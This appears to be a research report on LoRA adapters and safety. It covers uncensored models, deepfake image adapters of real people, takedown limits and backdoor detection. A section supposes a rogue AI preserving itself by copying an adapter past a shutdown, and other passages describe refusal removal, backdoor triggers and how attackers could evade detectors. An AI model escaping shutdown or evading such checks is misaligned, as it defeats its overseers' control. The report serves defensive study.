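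Constellation Research quotes a later Hugging Face report that counts 151,448 Qwen derivatives of all kinds, up from 134,553 in the table, and puts the growth at 180 to 210 repositories a day during the first seven months of 2026. Hugging Face (2026) reported that the whole site had more than 2 million public models in 2025.

Nearly all of these small add-on files are LoRAs. Hugging Face's *Beyond LoRA* (2026) examined 20,834 model cards that mention exactly one method of this kind, and 98.4% named LoRA. Adapters have also become more common with each generation of image models. *We Should Chart an Atlas of All the World's Models* (2025) found that adapters made up about half of the models derived from an early version of the image generator Stable Diffusion and an overwhelming majority of those derived from the newer Flux.

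These figures count repositories, so they are a poor measure of use. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) grouped Hugging Face downloads by how people had made the models. Supervised fine-tuning accounted for 21%. Parameter-efficient fine-tuning, the family of methods that includes LoRA, accounted for 5%, applied to models that someone had already modified.

### Language models without refusals

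People share thousands of language models with their refusals removed, usually under the label "uncensored". Lin, Li and colleagues found 11,598 of them among more than 700,000 language models on Hugging Face (*Consiglieres in the Shadow*, 2025). The number of new ones rose from 42 to 872 between April 2023 and March 2025. They averaged 15,461 downloads each, but a few very popular models raise this average, and the tenth most downloaded had 2.6 million.

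10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) covers 12,360 repositories from January 2024 to early March 2026. Of these, 3,471 held original uncensored models, 8,164 held compressed copies, 547 held merges with other models and 178 held malicious datasets. The researchers found candidates by keyword and had GPT-5 sort them, but did not check a sample by hand. They counted repositories, so the same weights can appear several times.

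Neither study counts harmful adapters specifically. The original models that 10a Labs counted include some with an erased refusal direction and others fine-tuned with or without adapters, and 21% have no metadata about the method. Models labelled uncensored also don't always comply with unsafe requests. In a study by Sokhansanj (2025), cited by 10a Labs, they complied with 74.1% of them.

Each original had about 2.4 compressed copies on average. Roughly 1,800 of the copies were made from one producer's 192 originals, and without that producer the ratio falls to about 1.9. Three accounts made 52% of the copies. The people who removed refusals and the people who repackaged models were mostly different people.

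The copies are complete models quantised to run on home computers, so uncensored models have spread widely even without tiny files. Models with 3 to 8 billion weights make up 41% of the entries. At 4 bits per weight, each would take two to five minutes to copy at 100 megabits a second.

Convenience seems to matter more than size. 10a Labs also found 1,643 applications on GitHub, a site for sharing code, that used or recommended an uncensored model, and classed a quarter of them as explicitly malicious. The instructions for 43% of the applications included Ollama, a program that downloads and runs a model with one command, while 14% included direct downloads from Hugging Face. The number of new applications began to climb in mid-2025, when Ollama was maturing. A tool that made removing refusals much easier came out only later that year, and the number of new uncensored models then rose from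 about 89 a month to 338. People probably accept the larger download of a complete model because it is ready to use, whereas an adapter needs a matching base model and an extra step.

### Image adapters and the limits of takedowns

Adapters are much more central to the abuse of image models. *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) found 34,439 models that uploaders had tagged "Celebrity" on Civitai, a site for sharing image models. People had downloaded them almost 15 million times since November 2022, and 80% of the models were also tagged as LoRAs. The count includes every model with the "Celebrity" tag, whether or not anyone used it for sexual images, and leaves out models of real people without the tag. In a separate sample of 2,083 models of identifiable people, 96% depicted women.

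The two main hubs, Civitai and Hugging Face, had different rules at the time. Civitai banned sexual or suggestive images of real people on its own pages, but not the models that could produce them. Hugging Face prohibited content published without the consent of the people it represents. Hawkins and colleagues took this to cover such models, but still found nearly 200 on the site.

In May 2025, Civitai banned models of real people. 404 Media's *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow* reports that the company cited pressure from payment processors and new laws. Tensor.Art, a similar site, then restricted models of celebrities, according to 404 Media's *Payment Processors Are Pushing AI Porn Off Its Biggest Platforms*.

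Civitai deleted at least 50,000 models, but its users had begun to save them. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* used a list of the deleted files from two researchers to document that more than 5,000, about a tenth, had reappeared on Hugging Face by July. The share that survived was probably higher, since the uploads were continuing and people may have kept copies elsewhere.

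File size does make a difference in bulk copying like this. If each model were a 10 MB adapter, 5,000 of them would occupy 50 GB and take 67 minutes to copy at 100 megabits a second. At 14 GB each, they would occupy 70 TB and take 65 days to copy. Image adapters vary in size, so these figures are only illustrative, but a few volunteers can easily store the smaller collection.

Hugging Face enforced its rules unevenly. The news site Transformer sent it links to models designed to produce sexual images of celebrities. Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn* reports that the company removed some of the models but left up others, along with the accounts of the most active uploaders. 404 Media found nothing in the policy that explicitly prohibited models of real people, so either the wording had changed since Hawkins and colleagues read it or the two interpreted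 it differently.

Later evidence suggests that the gap between rules and practice continued, though this evidence concerns Spaces, applications that run on Hugging Face's own site. In *Unmoderated by Design* (2026), AI Forensics found signs of output checks built into only 3% of the Spaces it audited. It also built a prototype that automatically identifies Spaces able to produce intimate images of people without their consent, and argues that Hugging Face could do the same.

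### What can restore a deleted behaviour

On a single computer, an adapter is the easiest harmful modification to remove. Unloading it restores the original behaviour exactly. If someone has merged it, the operator can replace the merged model with a verified copy of the base model. Removing the behaviour from circulation is much harder, because other people may still have what they need to restore it:

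| What remains | What it takes to restore the behaviour |
|---|---|
| Another copy of the adapter | Loading it on the same base model |
| A merged model | Running it, with no adapter needed |
| The training data | Training a new adapter |
| A running model that has the behaviour | Training a new adapter on its answers |
| Only an open base model | Collecting new data or, for refusals, calculating the change from the model's activations |

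Every extra copy makes complete removal less likely. If a hub has a 90% chance of finding and deleting each of ten copies, and the chances are independent, the probability that at least one survives is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. In practice the chances are not independent, because exact copies share a hash and a hub can delete them together. Merged and quantised versions have different hashes, so the hub has to find them some other way.

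10a Labs argue that takedowns would achieve more if they targeted the few accounts that make most of the copies. One of the three largest such accounts, which had published 936 compressed copies, disappeared from Hugging Face after the researchers collected their data. They write that these models persist as further copies elsewhere, but don't report how many survived or whether downloads fell, so it is hard to tell how much the removal achieved. Other people could also take over the copying, since much of it is automated.

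Deleting every copy of an adapter would not prevent someone from making it again. Removing refusals from the largest Llama 2-Chat model cost less than $200 in 2023. Hawkins and colleagues report that making an image adapter of a particular person takes at most a few dozen photographs and well under an hour on a consumer-grade computer. A backdoor is harder to recreate exactly if nobody has kept the training data or a record of the trigger, though an attacker could train a different one. Deletion therefore helps most when people lack the skill or motivation to make a replacement.

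### Control of the base model

A company that keeps a model's weights private can act against every adapter for it at once. Customers may be able to fine-tune the model through an online service, but the resulting adapter runs on servers the company controls. The company can test an adapter before use, refuse to load it or delete it. It can also retire the base model, which leaves the adapters with nothing to modify. A copied adapter would be of little use without the base model.

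The company's control lasts only as long as the base model's weights stay private. A limit on outgoing data could slow the theft of a large base model but would barely slow the theft of a 10 MB adapter. Protecting the base model is therefore more important than protecting each adapter, unless the adapter itself contains secrets. The company's control also doesn't prevent anyone from using the model's answers to train an adapter for an open model.

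A developer gives up most of this control by releasing a model's weights. Anyone who has downloaded them can keep them, load any compatible adapter and leave out the filters that a company would apply to its own service. Withdrawing the official copy would make the model harder to find but would not affect existing downloads. Sites where people share files can still restrict what they host, as Civitai did with its ban, and developers can limit how much dangerous material the base model learns before release.

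### Could a rogue AI persist as an adapter?

A rogue AI is an AI system that acts against the wishes of the people responsible for it and may try to continue after they shut it down. Since adapters are small and can change a model's dispositions (its tendencies to act in certain ways), such a system might try to preserve its own dispositions in one. For this to work, all of the following would have to be true:

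1. What makes the system harmful is a disposition that is separate from its general abilities.
2. An adapter can hold that disposition.
3. The system can obtain or train such an adapter.
4. It can copy the file to a place that the shutdown doesn't affect.
5. A person or program there loads the adapter on a suitable base model and gives the model the means to act.
6. The restored system is similar enough to the original to count as the same threat.

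The experiments on refusals, misalignment and hidden loyalties showed that some harmful dispositions fit in an adapter. *On the Scaling of PEFT* proposes that, in useful personal models, the base model provides competence and each adapter holds preferences, skills, tool habits and memory-like updates. But a lasting goal that guides an agent through long tasks is more demanding than any harmful behaviour researchers have put into adapters.

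How easily the system could obtain an adapter depends on how its developers built the system. If it is an open model with a harmful adapter already loaded, the file exists and the system only needs access to it. If its dispositions come from pretraining or full fine-tuning, there is no such file, and the system would have to train one using suitable hardware and examples of its own behaviour. If the system runs on a company's private model, an adapter for that model is of no use elsewhere. The system could try to train an open model on its own answers, but there is little evidence on how well harmful behaviour transfers this way, and the new model might be much less capable.

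Copying a 10 MB adapter takes 0.8 seconds and is the easy part. The small size helps the system only if the system could not have copied a full model. If the base model is public, the system needs to copy only the adapter.

The argument is weakest on what happens after the adapter is copied. A person or program has to load the file on a computer that has the right base model and enough memory. To resume work as an agent, the restored model would also need tools (such as programs for browsing the web or running code), the passwords or permissions to use them, and a record of what it had been doing. The adapter supplies no hardware, tools or permissions, and few of the model's abilities.

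Training can store some facts in an adapter, but a text file can hold the same facts without training and is just as easy to copy. Instructions in the file can also give an open model some of the dispositions that an adapter can, particularly if the model no longer refuses harmful requests. A search limited to adapters would miss these files.

"Persistence" can also mean two things. A harmful tendency might reappear in another model, as already happens whenever people share models without refusals, and it could do damage even if the new model knew nothing about the old one. Or the same agent might continue its earlier plans, which would require memory, tools and computing power as well as the adapter. The small size of adapters makes it more plausible that a tendency will reappear, but does little to make an agent's survival more likely.

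Neither the surveys of Hugging Face and Civitai nor the news reports about them describe an AI system that made, copied or reloaded an adapter to keep itself running. In the cases they document, people trained the models, merged them and saved them from deletion. They were not designed to detect rogue AI, so they are weak evidence that it has never happened. The argument is hypothetical for now, but it gives operators who shut down a misbehaving agent a reason to check which adapters it could read or train, since verifying the base model would not reveal them.

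## Detecting a harmful adapter

An adapter file contains the entire change it makes to the model, whereas full fine-tuning mixes a harmful change into billions of weights that are mostly useful. A defender can compute the adapter's update BA for each matrix and inspect it, or compare the model's answers with the adapter on and off. Researchers have built detectors of both kinds, mainly for backdoors.

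### Singular values

One can always write the r pieces of an adapter's update in a standard form:

ΔW = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + … + σ_r u_r v_rᵀ

Here v is a piece's input direction, u is its output direction and σ is its strength, or singular value. The singular values are listed from largest to smallest. The v directions are all at right angles to one another, as are the u directions, so the pieces do not overlap. A rank-16 adapter has at most 16 nonzero singular values in each matrix. If the first is much larger than the rest, the update changes the output mostly along one direction.

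A backdoor links a trigger to a response, which is simpler than a skill such as programming, so it might show up as one unusually dominant piece of the adapter.

### A detector with no errors

Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone*, built a detector on this idea. It computes five statistics for an update:

| Statistic | How to compute it | What it measures |
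|---|---|---|
| Largest singular value | σ₁ | Strength of the main direction |
| Frobenius norm | √(σ₁² + … + σ_r²) | Overall size of the update |
| Concentration | σ₁ / (σ₁ + … + σ_r) | Share of the total strength in the main direction |
| Entropy | −Σ pⱼ log pⱼ, where pⱼ is the share of σⱼ | How evenly the strength is spread |
| Kurtosis | From the individual entries of ΔW | Whether a few entries are far larger than the rest |

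The detector does this for the query, key, value and output attention matrices of one layer, which gives 20 numbers per adapter. A logistic regression multiplies each number by a learned weight, adds the results and converts the total into a score between 0 and 1. The detector flags any adapter whose score is above a threshold.

The researchers trained all the adapters themselves. For each of three base models (Llama-3.2-3B, Qwen2.5-3B and Gemma-2-2B), they used 400 clean and 100 backdoored adapters to fit the detector, then tested it on 50 new adapters of each kind. The clean adapters were trained on eight public datasets covering instructions, reasoning, question answering, programming and classification. Half of the backdoored adapters responded to a rare token and half to an ordinary-looking phrase. The detector classified all 300 test adapters correctly.

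The detector was tested on new adapters, but the same team made them in the same way as the ones used to fit it. The benchmark description doesn't name the ordinary task that the backdoored adapters learned, so the detector may partly have been detecting a difference in task. The paper also doesn't report how often the backdoors worked.

The adapters also seem to have modified only the attention matrices of layer 21, the same matrices the detector examined. Adapters shared in public often cover many layers and include the feed-forward matrices, which is where backdoors mostly sit when an adapter modifies those matrices. A combined measure of how easily the two groups could be told apart was 0.79 at layer 21 and 0.07 at layer 9. Changing the rank between 8 and 32 had less effect than changing the layer.

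### A statistic that failed on a larger model

Lelle tested simpler statistics, one at a time, on the classifier adapters described earlier. The most successful one starts with the size of the update in each matrix, adjusted for the matrix's dimensions:

s = ‖BA‖ / √(d_in × d_out)

where ‖BA‖ is the Frobenius norm. The statistic is the standard deviation of s over all the matrices in the adapter, so it is high when the adapter changes some matrices much more than others. Computing it takes less than a second on an ordinary processor.

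Lelle measured performance by AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen backdoored adapter scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one. An AUC of 1 means the two groups' scores don't overlap, and 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Base model | Clean adapters | Backdoored adapters | AUC of this statistic | Best AUC of 19 statistics |
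|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 4 | 30 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 4 | 19 | 0.645 | 0.697 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 3 | 3 | 0.556 | 1.000 |

On the 7B model, the random seed used in training changed the statistic more than the backdoor did. The average shift caused by a backdoor was 4.2 times the spread among clean adapters on the 1.5B model, but only 0.26 times the spread on the 7B model. The 7B test included six adapters with weak backdoors, which worked only 6% or 26% of the time on average, but strong backdoors were also hard to detect. Three adapters with 96% average attack success had values from 5.80 to 6.36 (in units of 0.00001), while the clean ones ranged from 5.78 to 6.32. With the threshold set to flag no clean adapters, even the best of the 19 statistics caught only nine of the 19 backdoored ones.

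The perfect score on Llama came from a different statistic, the average size of the update, and is weak evidence. With three adapters in each group, a meaningless statistic would rank all the backdoored adapters above the clean ones one time in 20, and Lelle tried 19 statistics. With four clean and 30 backdoored adapters, that chance falls to about one in 46,000, so the result on the 1.5B model is very unlikely to be luck.

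Thresholds did not carry over between ranks either. The threshold for rank 16 missed all three backdoored adapters at rank 8 and flagged all three clean ones at rank 32, because higher-rank adapters had larger values whether or not they had a backdoor. Within each rank, the values still separated backdoored adapters from clean ones. A defender can therefore use a different threshold for each rank, but needs clean adapters of that rank for comparison.

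### Why the two results differ

Studies differ on which properties of an adapter best reveal a backdoor. In Lelle's adapters for the 1.5B model, the size of the update was the best sign, and its concentration in a few directions was close to useless, with AUCs between 0.52 and 0.64. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues found nearly the reverse. Size was their weakest statistic, with an average AUC of 0.57 to 0.61, while concentration reached 0.75 to 0.83 and kurtosis reached 0.98 on Llama.

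Several differences in method could explain this. Lelle's adapters changed every layer, including the feed-forward matrices, and the statistics summarised all of them in one number, so a signal from a few matrices could easily get lost. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues kept the four attention matrices separate and used 100 backdoored examples to learn how to combine 20 weak signals. No single statistic separated the groups perfectly, so combining them helped. The team also tested no model larger than about 3 billion weights, so their detector is untested in the case where Lelle's failed.

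Running the 20-number detector on Lelle's 7B adapters would show whether a better method can overcome the variation between seeds. Until someone runs that test, the 100% figure is established only for adapters made in one particular way. Both methods also need recalibrating for each base model. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues found that adapters for different model families differed more from one another than clean adapters did from backdoored ones.

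### Testing behaviour with probes

A behavioural detector runs the adapter and looks for odd reactions. Lelle's detector reuses the test of putting phrases in front of prompt injections, with a list of 21 phrases. For each phrase, r is the share of injections that the classifier labels harmless. Two numbers summarise the results:

mean rate = average of r over all phrases

gap = highest r − average r

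A clean adapter catches nearly all injections whatever phrase precedes them, so its highest and average miss rates both stay near zero. A weak backdoor responds to one phrase, which produces a large gap between the two rates. In one adapter, the highest rate was 53% and the average was 9%, a gap of 44 percentage points. A strong backdoor also responds to similar phrases, which raises the average.

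The detector did not need the exact trigger. With related phrases in the list, it separated all 30 backdoored adapters for the 1.5B model from the four clean ones. After Lelle removed every related phrase, the detector still caught 25 of the 30 using the gap and 26 using the mean, with no false alarms. All the missed adapters had unreliable backdoors.

Unlike the weight statistic, the gap worked on other models without recalibration, using the threshold of 0.025 from the 1.5B model. On Qwen2.5-7B, one clean adapter scored 0.016 and six backdoored ones scored between 0.38 and 0.85. On Llama-3.2-1B, one clean adapter scored 0.012 and three backdoored ones scored between 0.17 and 0.60. The wide margins are encouraging, but one clean adapter per model is too few to estimate how often the detector would flag a harmless adapter.

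The method failed with the longer trigger made of common words. When no probe resembled that trigger, the three backdoored adapters had gaps of 0.019, 0.025 and 0.031, while a clean one had 0.029. The backdoors worked 67 to 90% of the time. The mean rate did slightly better, clearly flagging two of the three. A defender who doesn't know the trigger can't tell whether the probe list covers it.

Searching for triggers automatically might help. In a small trial on three clean and three backdoored adapters, Lelle used a program that tried random phrases and kept improving the most effective ones. It separated the two groups perfectly. STRIP, an older method that checks how certain a model's predictions remain despite added distracting text, ranked all six the wrong way round. It relies on backdoored models staying unusually certain, but here the clean classifiers were more certain.

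Detection is also easier than usual with Lelle's classifier because there is only one wrong answer to watch for. If an adapter writes free text, the planted behaviour could be inserting a brand name, an insult or a security flaw, and a defender would have to decide what counts as suspicious.

### Watching for the trigger in use

*Watch the Weights* (Zhong and Raghunathan, 2025) describes a method that detects a backdoor trigger when someone uses it, so the trigger doesn't have to be guessed in advance. The method takes the 20 strongest output directions of the weight change in two matrices per layer. It records the normal range of the model's activations along each direction, then flags any input that produces activations outside that range. The idea is that activations along a backdoor's direction stay small until the trigger appears.

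They tested the method on five backdoored models made with adapters. It flagged every triggered conversation for four of the models and 67% for the fifth, with false alarms on less than 0.5% of ordinary inputs. They attribute the weaker result to the trigger's words, which were already common in the ordinary conversations used to set the normal range. They report a much better result after changing those words.

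Setting the range takes many ordinary inputs. For each direction, the nth ordinary input has a 1/n chance of exceeding the highest value so far and a 1/n chance of falling below the lowest. With t directions, the false-alarm rate is therefore at most about 2t/n. A model with 32 layers has 1,280 directions, so guaranteeing a rate below 1% takes about 256,000 inputs, though the actual rate may fall faster because many directions are correlated.

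The method needs only the weights before and after fine-tuning, so it should still work after the adapter is merged into the base model, provided the defender has the right base model to compare against. It also worked on fully fine-tuned models, flagging 93 to 100% of triggered conversations on average. But it can't show that an adapter is safe before use, because it finds nothing if the trigger never appears in the traffic.

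### Reading what an adapter was trained on

Some newer methods try to describe what fine-tuning taught a model. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) ran 10,000 pieces of ordinary web text through a model before and after fine-tuning, and averaged the difference in activations at the first few tokens. This average difference reflected the subject of the training data, even though the web text was unrelated to it. For a model trained on risky financial advice, the difference translated into words such as "stocks" and "investments". Adding a scaled-up version of it to the model's activations made the model write about investing when asked for a joke.

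The researchers gave these results to an AI agent, which had to identify the purpose of the fine-tuning and could also ask both versions of the model five questions. It identified the general purpose of 91% of 33 test models. An agent that could only chat with the models identified 39%, even with 50 questions. Six of the 33 had emergent misalignment from training on bad medical, financial or sports advice. For three of these, the agent detected the bad training data or odd behaviour from the activation differences alone.

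However, identifying an adapter's topic is easier than recognising that the adapter is harmful. For the misaligned models, naming the topic, such as medicine, counted as a success, and a harmless medical adapter might leave much the same trace. The matched narrow and broad medical adapters from cds-jb would be suitable for testing this.

The traces also depend on narrow training. They weakened sharply when the training data was more varied, and ordinary chat training left few or none. Minder and colleagues think the model overfits to what all its training examples share, and they warn that the models researchers build for such tests may be unrealistically easy to interpret.

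*Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models* (Goel, Kim and colleagues, 2025) describes a second adapter that makes a fine-tuned model explain in words how it has changed. The researchers train this adapter on many artificial weight changes with known effects. They test it on reporting hidden behaviours and summarising newly learned facts, and present it as a proof of concept.

### Refusals and emergent misalignment

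Neither Lelle nor Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues tested adapters that remove refusals or cause emergent misalignment, so their statistics may not detect such adapters. But both behaviours appear without a trigger, so they are much easier to test for directly.

A defender can test whether an adapter weakens refusals by sending the same harmful requests to the model with and without it. A few dozen requests would be enough to detect an adapter that weakens refusals as much as the one for Llama 2-Chat. The test can't show whether the adapter's maker intended this, because training on harmless data can also weaken refusals. That may not matter to whoever runs the model, since the adapter is unsafe either way.

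A defender might sometimes also be able to detect refusal removal from the weights. The calculated rank-1 edit uses the same B in every matrix, so a defender could compute B from the base model and look for it. This method follows from the algebra but has not been tested. An adapter trained on examples may not have this pattern.

Emergent misalignment takes more questions to detect because most answers are normal. Drake and Eberstadt's rank-64 adapter gave misaligned answers 1.3% of the time. If the answers are independent, a sample of 100 would contain no misaligned answer 27% of the time. Their rank-1 adapter gave misaligned answers 10.4% of the time, so a sample of the same size would almost certainly contain at least one. A model that misbehaves only in certain contexts could answer any number of general questions normally.

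### Weakening a known backdoor

Liu and colleagues tried to neutralise backdoors by adding a second adapter, trained on normal answers to questions containing the trigger. They assumed that the defender already knew the trigger. Combining this defensive adapter with the backdoored mathematics adapter reduced the share of answers containing the inserted brand name from 92.5% to 75%. For the other backdoor, the positivity score rose from 32 to 48, still far below the clean adapter's 76. Doubling the defensive training data weakened both backdoors further but did not remove them. The mathematics scores hardly changed.

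Much of this effect may not have come from the defensive training. Combining the same backdoored adapters with an ordinary programming adapter weakened them almost as much, to 80% for the brand name and a positivity score of 45. A defender who knows the trigger would usually do better to delete the backdoored adapter and train a clean one.

### Adaptive attackers and merged files

Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues assume that the attacker doesn't know about their detector. An attacker who knew about it could check an adapter against it before publishing, and try to train one that passes. The researchers expect this to make the backdoor less effective, but they did not measure by how much. Lelle also did not test attackers who adapt to the detector. Anyone who knew the probe list could pick a trigger unlike anything on it.

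Detecting merged adapters is another open problem. Lelle treats weight inspection as unavailable after merging. Even where a defender can recover the update by subtracting the base model's weights, it is unknown how much rounding or later quantisation these statistics can tolerate.

### False alarms among 100,000 adapters

Every test described here used a far higher proportion of harmful adapters than a defender is likely to meet. Nobody has measured what share of public adapters are harmful, and that share largely determines how likely a flagged adapter is to be harmful.

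Suppose a site scans 100,000 adapters, 100 of which are harmful, with a detector that catches every harmful adapter and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. The detector flags the 100 harmful adapters and 999 harmless ones, so only about 9% of the flagged adapters are harmful.

| Harmful adapters among 100,000 | False alarms | Share of flagged adapters that are harmful |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,000 | 1% |
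| 100 | 999 | 9% |
| 1,000 | 990 | 50% |

The true false-alarm rate may be higher than the assumed 1%. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues found no false alarms among 50 clean adapters for each model, but that result is compatible with a true rate of up to about 6%, which would mean roughly 6,000 false alarms. Showing that the rate is below 1% would take about 300 clean adapters with no false alarms, and they would have to be representative of the adapters people upload. Lelle's four clean adapters are too few to establish a rate, particularly since Lelle also used them to set the threshold.

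A site could use a weight scan to choose which adapters to test more thoroughly. Scanning 100,000 files at one second each takes about 28 hours on one processor. Lelle's behavioural test needs 1,260 model runs per adapter (21 phrases with 60 prompts each). Testing the whole collection would take 126 million runs, while testing only the 1,099 flagged files would take 1.4 million. If the second test also had a 1% false-positive rate, caught every harmful adapter, and its errors were independent of the first test's, it would leave about 10 harmless files alongside the 100 harmful ones. The assumption of independence is doubtful, because an adapter with an unusual but harmless purpose could look strange to both tests.
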